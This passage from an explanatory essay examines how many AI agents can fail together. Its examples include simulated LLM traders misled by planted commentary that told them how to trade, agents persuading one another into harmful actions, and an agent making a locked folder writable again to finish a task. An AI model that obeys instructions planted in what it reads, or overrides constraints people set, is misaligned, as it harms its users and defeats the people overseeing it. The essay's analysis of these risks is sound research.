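In the next experiment, each agent also received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower estimate. When the true value jumped to 120, an agent that believed the comments would have estimated it at about 96 and sold at a price of 100, when it should have bought. In a market of only language-model agents, tracking error reached five to seven times its level in a market of only noise traders. Depending on the model, 42% to 68% of the agents' orders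 moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% under neutral commentary.

Random traders did better because their mistakes were unrelated and largely cancelled out. The agents all received the same false comments, so each additional agent pushed the price further from the true value. But the comments also told the agents how to trade, so the experiment tests both how readily they follow a planted instruction and how well they judge bad news. A model trained to ignore instructions in market commentary might have done much better.

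The simulation was also small, with one asset and only five runs of each set-up in the first experiment and three in the second. Real markets contain people who would notice a mispriced asset and trade against the agents. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the results apply outside finance.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) propose that traders who share an error make prices more volatile, but that this multiplies extreme losses only if their AI's predictions also influence the values being predicted. Using American fund managers' holdings from 2013 to 2024, they estimate that this feedback makes extreme losses 18–54% larger. They infer the extent of AI use partly from how similar those holdings became, so the estimate depends on AI having caused the similarity.

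Correlation measured in calm conditions may also be a poor guide to risk in a crisis. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates several firms that train agents on similar data for similar goals. The correlation between the agents' positions was about the same in calm and stressed conditions, but the risk of their suffering large losses together rose from 39.2% in calm conditions to 79.3% under stress. The paper's explanation is that a strong common signal overwhelms the small differences between agents.

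### Agents that follow one another

The café owners could try to avoid a common error by giving each agent a different model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that this would not be enough if the agents also respond to each other. In their mathematical model, each agent causes some harm of its own and adds a fraction, λ, of the average harm caused by the others. If the agents' own harm averages 0.15 and λ is 0.5, the reactions add 0.075, then 0.0375 and so on, raising the average to 0.30. In general, the final average is the original average divided by 1 − λ.

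With a constant λ, following others raises average harm but does not make a large group unpredictable, because the agents' individual errors still cancel around the higher average. The result changes if λ rises under stress. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which λ is 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 under stress, which occurs in 3% of cases. Average harm is 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, in normal conditions and 0.15/0.4, or about 0.38, under stress. The whole group gets worse at once, even though every agent runs on a different model. Harm averages 0.29 in the worst 5% of cases, against 0.17 over all cases.

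This depends on two assumptions besides the rise in λ. The stress must reach all the agents together, so they share an event even though they share no model. The agents' own errors must also tend in the same direction. If those errors averaged zero, with some agents ordering too much milk and others too little, a large group would have almost no average error to amplify. A different mathematical model, in which agents act in turn and copy whoever went first, might not need this second assumption.

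Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture that no experiment has tested. The nearest evidence they cite is an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), which repeated with language models a herding study first run on financial professionals. The models followed the crowd less than the professionals did, relying on their own private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51%. When the researchers told them to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some cases where doing so was profitable. The tendency to follow others therefore depends on the operator's instructions as well as on the model.

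In this theory, separating the agents into groups that cannot see each other helps, but only slowly as the number of groups grows. In the example, the worst cases exceed the average by about 0.12 with one group, 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64. These reductions require stress to strike each group independently, whereas a nationwide ban on sitting in cafés would reach all 64 groups on the same night.

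Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that persuade each other to do something harmful. Suppose that each compromised agent passes the problem to 0.8 others on average through technical links such as shared passwords. The problem dies out because each round is smaller than the last. If each agent also persuades 0.4 others to take the same action, and those agents spread it both ways, the average rises to 1.2. In their simulation, such an outbreak reached 31% of the agents. This is closer to the landlord who could not pay a maintenance firm than to ten shops closing under one order, since the later agents fail only because earlier ones did.

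### Changing the models or changing the rules

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested several ways of making agents act less alike. He simulated agents that manage investments for many clients and, in the main version, together hold 5% of the stock market. Half reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten halve their exposure to shares after a client has lost 15%. Kohli measured the worst 1% of the five-day market falls that the agents' own trading caused.

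| Change to the simulation | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers in place of one dominant provider | No measurable change |
| Random noise added to each agent's opinions | Between no change and 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' trading after unusually heavy flows | 35% smaller |
| Different settings for each agent's selling rules | 52% smaller |
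| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

More providers made no difference because the agents' opinions were mostly about which shares to prefer. An agent that turned against one company sold its shares and bought another's, which hardly moved the market. The big falls came when automatic rules made many agents reduce their shareholdings at the same time, and agents on different models had the same rules. The ten tenants likewise all withheld rent after reading the same template letter. A shared rule or set of instructions, like a shared model, may make agents respond alike.

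The number of providers did matter when one of them was faulty. Kohli fed false bad news to the agents of a single provider for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, 0.67% when it served 40% and 0.19% when it served 10%. When the false news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3%, whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares. Using several providers limits the damage from a fault in one model, but not from false news that reaches all of them.

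Nagaraj and Lee mainly recommend limiting dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. Kohli's results support this as protection against a faulty model, but suggest that it would do little about rules for selling that every firm has copied.

Kohli's agents follow fixed formulas rather than using language models. He took the correlation between providers from Ross and colleagues, so his results do not independently confirm theirs. The simulated market contains 20 large American companies, treated as equal in size. Other investors appear only in the formula for how far a sale moves the price, so nobody can buy shares when they become cheap. Kohli points out that investors who could trade might soften price falls or make them worse by selling first.

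The finding about selling rules is more robust than the exact percentages. Kohli tested the combined changes again under 14 other sets of assumptions, and they reduced the worst falls by 59–70% each time, with no measurable cost to clients. But the best single change depended on the selling rule. When all agents sold in response to volatility, varying their settings worked much better than slowing their trades. When they all sold after losses, slower trading helped, but varying their settings made no clear difference.

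### Outages and a blackout

Little evidence exists outside simulations. There seems to be no public record of how large numbers of language-model agents responded when the same outage or rule change affected them all.

The outages of 3 September 2026 come close in scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had disruptions that morning, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. SpaceX traced the failure of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to its computing centre in Memphis. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error for its failure and that nobody had confirmed a common cause. Cursor, a coding tool that uses several companies' models, also had problems because Grok and Claude failed together, so having more than one supplier did not fully protect it.

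An outage like this stops agents from working, so it reveals little about how they would choose to respond to a changed situation. The same is true of a later failure at OpenAI. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026) records that customers could not start new runs of OpenAI's Workspace Agents for nearly ten hours. ITPro also mentioned speculation that users of Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. If they did, that was a correlated response by people, and agents with the same backup provider could overload it in the same way.

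Driving software provides a better-documented case. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. It also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from the company that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused a spike in these requests, creating a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) described taxis that froze and caused traffic jams.

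Each request was a sensible precaution for one car at one junction. But suppose a support team can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receives 20. If a blackout raises the number to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute and reaches 3,000 after an hour. Testing one car, or ten, would not reveal the problem.

All three causes of similar behaviour were present. The blackout reached every robotaxi in the affected area, the cars had the same software, and some then blocked others. A commentary published by Stanford CIS noted that, because of this blocking, clearing a street might mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

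During the blackout, Waymo had its cars pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported in January that the company was updating the whole fleet with more information about regional power cuts. Because the cars share their software, a single update can correct all of them before the next blackout, but any mistake in it would also affect the whole fleet.

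## What the lease cases can and cannot teach about AI agents

Waymo could correct its cars with one update because it had itself written the rule they followed at dark traffic lights. But most instructions to AI agents come from users, who seldom say what should happen if circumstances change. Contracts leave similar gaps, and researchers were comparing contracts with instructions to AI before today's agents existed.

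### Gaps in contracts and in instructions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with a reward function, the rule an AI system uses to score outcomes. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and some facts are hard to prove in court. Designers of reward functions face much the same limits, so the paper treats faulty reward functions as routine.

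One of its examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties do not mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. The same problem arose in *Taylor v Caldwell*, where a music hall burned down.

In another example, a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box she carries across a room will walk round a vase in her path, although her contract does not mention vases. Law and custom supply the missing term, and she knows she could lose money or her job if she breaks the vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore it. Law and custom also limit what the worker owes, so she does not have to finish the job if her employer locks her out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems will need a way to consult outside norms, as the worker does, because nobody can write all those norms into a reward function.

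Today's agents take instructions in ordinary language, which brings them closer to the worker. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies to them the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of someone else, the principal. It quotes an American statement of that law, under which an agent must "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of using legal rules and methods in designing AI systems, and notes that agency law sometimes requires an agent to ask its principal for clarification.

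In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well people and language models could predict a missing contract term. They hid a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated, described an event that would trigger it and asked what the term was. Members of the public were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88% of the time. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%. An agent may therefore guess an ordinary user's wishes fairly well but an unusual user's much less well.

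The hidden terms covered events the parties had thought about. Arbel and Hoffman argue that models could probably recover many terms that parties never wrote, but this is harder to check because there is no original wording to compare with the prediction.

All this work is about contracts and instructions in general. Using the European Medicines Agency's lease and the pandemic rent cases as a guide for AI agents is a further inference, as are the four policies below.

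### Four policies

If an event makes the assumption behind an instruction false, the English cases suggest that the agent should carry on unless the task has become radically different from the one the user set. Extra cost or delay would not be enough reason to stop. This test protects users from agents that give up too soon, but it works only if the agent understands what has changed.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested this with computer tasks that an agent had already solved. They changed something the solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only, but kept the task solvable. The average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks and from 56.2% to 39.8% on another. The agents often found evidence of the change but did not work out its cause. The researchers chose changes that would defeat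 the original solution, so the figures do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary work.

An agent must also recognise when it cannot carry on. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changed the situation partway through 227 tasks. Some became impossible, and the agent was supposed to recognise this and tell the user. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 35.39% of all the tasks. One common error was continuing to act on outdated information. Companies have released newer models since both tests.

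"Carry on" also needs a limit. In Singh and colleagues' example, an agent can succeed by making the folder writable again, but outside a test somebody may have locked the folder on purpose. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent might break free of constraints that keep it from its goal. When a port closes, an agent should look for somewhere else to store the goods rather than try to get into the port anyway.

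An agent could instead follow the approach of German law, presuming that the premise has failed and then checking this user's circumstances. If a port closed, the agent would have to find out whether this user still needed the space before cancelling anything. The agent might wrongly stop at the presumption, much as the Dresden court halved KiK's rent without finding out what the shop had lost. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes a similar error, in which an agent abandons a user's conditional request although it could have checked the condition with one of its tools. The paper also lists trusting a user's report without verifying it as an error, so the agent may need to do more than ask the user.

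A third policy is to have every agent use a fixed formula, such as the Dresden court's halving of the rent or the Dutch calculation, to decide how much to give up. Users and warehouses can then predict what the agents will do.

Finally, the agents could pause on a shared signal, much as a moratorium temporarily stops landlords from evicting tenants. If a port authority announced a closure, for example, every agent would stop making irreversible decisions for a set period. The announcement might also help the agents identify what has happened. When Singh and colleagues told the models what had changed, but not how to deal with it, the models recovered a substantial part of their lost performance.

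### A closed port and 1,000 bookings

Suppose 1,000 firms each use a purchasing agent, and each agent holds one storage booking at the same port. Each booking reserves space for four containers for the next 120 days. The port then closes for 30 days, and no cargo can enter or leave. When it reopens, 700 of the firms will still need their space. The other 300 will not, because they have sent their cargo to a different port.

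Businesses with goods trapped inside the port buy 50 bookings a day. An agent can cancel its firm's booking at any time but cannot undo the cancellation. The firm receives £3,000 if the warehouse finds a buyer that day and nothing if it does not. When there are more cancellations than buyers, chance decides which cancelled bookings are resold. For simplicity, the warehouse does not offer unsold space again during the closure. A firm that cancels and still needs space must pay £5,000 for a new booking.

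The table shows what the firms gain or lose compared with keeping every booking. The two columns of averages are for the case where the agents all cancel on the same day. The last column is for the case where the warehouse accepts only 50 cancellations a day.

| Policy | Bookings cancelled | Average for a firm that needs its space | Average for a firm that does not | All firms, same day | All firms, 50 a day |
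|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Presume, then check | 300 | £0 | +£500 | +£150,000 | +£900,000 |
| Presume, but skip the check | 1,000 | −£4,850 | +£150 | −£3,350,000 | −£500,000 |
| Formula: give up a quarter | 250 | −£1,100 | +£150 | −£725,000 | −£125,000 |
| Pause for five days, then check | 300 | £0 | +£500 | +£150,000 | +£900,000 |

Agents that carry on keep all 1,000 bookings, because the closure takes up only a quarter of the 120 days and the space will be usable again. This suits the 700 firms that need the space. The other 300 together miss the chance to make £900,000, and the businesses with trapped goods have nowhere to store them. If the bookings had covered only the 30 days of the closure, the task would have been radically different and the agents would have had to stop.

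Agents that presume and then check correctly identify the 300 bookings that nobody needs. But they all do so on the same day, when only 50 buyers are waiting. Each firm therefore has a one-in-six chance of receiving £3,000, an average of £500, whereas a firm whose agent cancelled alone would have received the full £3,000. Together the agents waste £750,000, even though each judged its own firm's needs correctly.

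If the agents skip the check, all 1,000 cancel. The 50 buyers pay £150,000 in total, and the 700 firms that still need space spend £3.5 million replacing it.

The formula in the table bases the amount of space given up on the length of the closure. Since the port is shut for a quarter of the booking period, each agent gives up one of its four container spaces. Together they release the equivalent of 250 bookings, close to the 300 that nobody needs, but 175 of the 250 come from the 700 firms that need all their space. The other firms give up only 75 and keep 225 that they have no use for.

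A formula would do better with one more input, the share of each agent's space whose cargo had gone elsewhere. If each agent gave up that share, 300 agents would cancel all their space and 700 would cancel none. The Dutch formula includes lost turnover and grants for a similar reason. The more facts a formula uses about each firm, the more it resembles an individual check.

The five-day pause gives the agents time to find out which firms still need their space, but by itself it only moves the rush from the first day to the sixth. A pause until the port reopens would avoid the rush, but by then the trapped goods could leave and the buyers would be gone. A shared signal also creates a new risk, because a false announcement would stop all 1,000 agents at once, including those with ships about to unload. False commentary similarly misled all the agents in Ross and colleagues' simulated markets.

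### Spreading out the cancellations

The last column of the table shows the effect of a shared limit, with the warehouse accepting 50 cancellations a day. The 300 firms that no longer need their space all find buyers within six days, and no firm waits more than five days for its turn. Their total rises from £150,000 to £900,000. The warehouse does not need to know which models the agents use or why they are cancelling.

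A limit also gives people time to notice a mistake. If agents that skipped the check cancelled 50 bookings on the first day, about 35 would belong to firms that still needed them. Each of those firms would lose £2,000, the cost of a new booking less the £3,000 from the sale. If somebody stopped the agents that evening, the other 665 firms that needed their bookings would keep them. If nobody noticed, all 1,000 bookings would be gone after 20 days, and the firms as a group would have lost £500,000.

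Even without a limit, the agents could spread out their cancellations by each picking a day at random from the next ten. If the 300 did this, about 30 would cancel on a typical day, and hardly ever more than 50. This needs no central organiser, but the agents must draw separate random numbers. If they are copies of one model and all pick the third day, they will still cancel at the same time. The agents also need a reasonable estimate of how many will cancel. If all 1,000 cancelled over ten days, about 100 would do so each day and half would find no buyer.

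Kohli's simulation suggests that older, slower systems staggered decisions as a side effect. He compared agents that check risk every day and trade at once with older automated advisers that reviewed each client every 21 trading days, on different days for different clients. Both reached the same assessments of shares, but the worst market falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the agents. The older advisers also ignored small changes in a portfolio, so the staggered reviews explain only part of the difference.

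A limit is harder to arrange when the agents deal with many warehouses or come from competing suppliers, because nobody sees the total. Kohli shows that companies could add up their clients' trades without revealing any one client's trades. The port's warehouses could similarly publish a running total of cancellations while keeping their customers' names private.

### Nobody bargained with the agent

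The European Medicines Agency had bargained over the risk of leaving its offices, so the court could reasonably hold it to its lease. A purchasing agent does not negotiate over risk, is not paid to bear it, and loses nothing if the booking becomes useless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made a similar point about reward functions, which people and machines do not bargain over the way parties bargain over a contract.

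All the money in the table belongs to firms, so there is no loss to divide between a firm and its agent. The lease cases may help to decide what an instruction still requires after its premise has failed, but the courts' reasons for making one party pay do not apply to a firm and its agent.

Each firm has a contract with the warehouse, and contract law applies to it directly. An English court would probably hold a firm to a 120-day booking despite a 30-day closure. An agent that decided the booking had lost its purpose and stopped paying would put its firm in breach. Whether an instruction's premise has failed is therefore a separate question from whether a contract has been frustrated. The agent can stop pursuing a plan that no longer makes sense, but doing so does not release its user from the contract.

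People also behave differently when they might have to pay. The worker avoids the vase partly because breaking it could cost her money. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language-model agents negotiate and perform contracts, and found that the agents left out useful terms about future events and broke promises when convenient. Instructing them not to break promises made them do so less, but often made the contracts much less valuable. Developers therefore cannot assume that a contractual duty will restrain an agent as it restrains a tenant.

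The people and companies behind the agent can pay, but it is hard to decide which of them should. As Reed and colleagues explain, the developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the task but may not know the limitations. A firm and its supplier could still agree in their contract who would pay if a faulty update made all the agents cancel at once, just as a lease allocates risk.

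### Deciding before anyone can check

The Federal Court of Justice already knew how long the closure had lasted when it ruled on KiK's rent. An agent may have to decide on the first morning of a closure, before the port authority has said whether the port will reopen in three days or three months. Marcus Smith J also had to judge an event in advance, but he had a full hearing first, and the losing party could appeal.

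Reed and colleagues argue that oversight after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage the risks of such agents. A court can order compensation for a wrongly cancelled booking, but by then another business may be using the space. The agent should therefore begin with steps it can reverse, such as keeping the booking, finding out where the cargo is and preparing a cancellation for the firm to approve. In the port example, the firm loses very little by being this cautious, because the 300 unwanted bookings take only six days to sell and the port is closed for thirty.

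However, waiting is sometimes risky. A five-day pause will ruin a lorry-load of fresh fish standing outside the port. An agent in that position needs permission to act before anybody answers its questions, within limits the firm has already set.

Consistency also helps less with agents than with judges. Two tenants with the same lease and the same losses should receive the same judgment. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes adapting methods judges use on unclear statutes so that AI systems interpret vague principles more consistently. But if 1,000 copies of a model interpret "keep our storage booking" in the same way, any mistake affects 1,000 firms before one of them can complain. Using different models may not help much, because Arbel and Hoffman found that models with different training kept giving the same answer about the missing terms.

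Copies of a model can still act differently if their users' circumstances differ. The agents that made an individual check distinguished the 300 unwanted bookings from the 700 others, although every agent followed the same policy. That check matters more for agents than it did for tenants, because without it copies of a model have no reason to behave differently.

### Asking the user

A court cannot learn what a landlord and tenant would have agreed just by asking them, because by the time of the hearing each side has a reason to give the answer that helps its case. An AI agent can often ask its user. The user is not trying to win a dispute and knows what they want now, which matters more than what they would have said when they gave the instruction.

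The wording of the question affects the answers. If the agents ask 1,000 managers "Shall I cancel the booking?", many may say yes because they have all seen the same alarming news. The agents could instead ask "Is your cargo still coming through this port?", which is a question of fact whose answer differs between firms. Each agent may be able to check the answer against shipping records, and can then explain what cancelling would cost.

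Asking also takes people's time. A thousand managers can each answer one question in a day, but a logistics company that runs 200 of the agents might receive 200 messages at once, much as Waymo's staff did during the blackout. The company could answer faster if the agents grouped bookings that raised the same question. It could also give the agents an instruction in advance, such as "Never cancel without asking, unless the cargo has already gone elsewhere." That would be a simple version of the closure clause that most of the pandemic tenants lacked.

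### Should an agent consider what other agents will do?

In the port example, an agent that ignores the others serves its firm badly. Each cancellation is worth £500 on average if all 300 cancel on the first day, but £3,000 if they take turns. A human broker who knew that hundreds of others were about to cancel would tell the client to wait, and the firm could fairly expect its agent to do the same.

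However, the other agents may be making the same prediction. If every agent expects a rush today, they all wait and the 50 buyers find nothing for sale. If they then conclude that the market is quiet, they all cancel tomorrow. Researchers study this difficulty through the El Farol Bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Each person must decide whether to go without knowing how many others will, and the bar is pleasant only when it is not too full. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that when everyone predicts in the same way, either attendance cycles or the space is used poorly.

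Mori and Johnson (2026) tested a version of this with language models in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could supply only one or two. They could see recent attendance but could not communicate. With three agents and one unit, the agents would overload the system in 25.9% of rounds if each made a request at random with a probability of one in three. Across all the experiments, groups of smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and groups of larger models in 72.5%.

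These results do not show that agents can never take others into account. The groups were tiny, and other differences between the runs may explain some of the gap between larger and smaller models. The agents earned points for guessing correctly whether the resource would be overloaded, and nobody had told them to prevent overloads or that the other players were language models. Even so, the random rule avoided overloads much better without predicting anything.

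A separate objection is that an agent that waits its turn may be disloyal to its user. In the example, waiting a few days costs a firm nothing, so its agent can wait without harming it. If the resale price fell by £200 a day, a firm whose turn came on the sixth day would lose £1,000 so that others could go first. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to an agent's loyalty and to the outsiders it deals with. A firm should at least know in advance if its agent may wait for the benefit of others. Competition authorities might also object if rival firms' agents privately agreed when to sell.

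These objections are weaker if the agent decides separately whether to cancel and when. Whether a firm still needs its booking depends on its own cargo, and the agent can learn almost nothing about that from the 299 other cancellations. If the other agents are copies that have read the same news, their cancellations are also poor evidence of how long the port will stay closed. The best time to cancel does depend on the other agents, because only 50 buyers come each day. The agent can wait a random time or join the warehouse's queue, and neither requires it to guess what the other agents are thinking.
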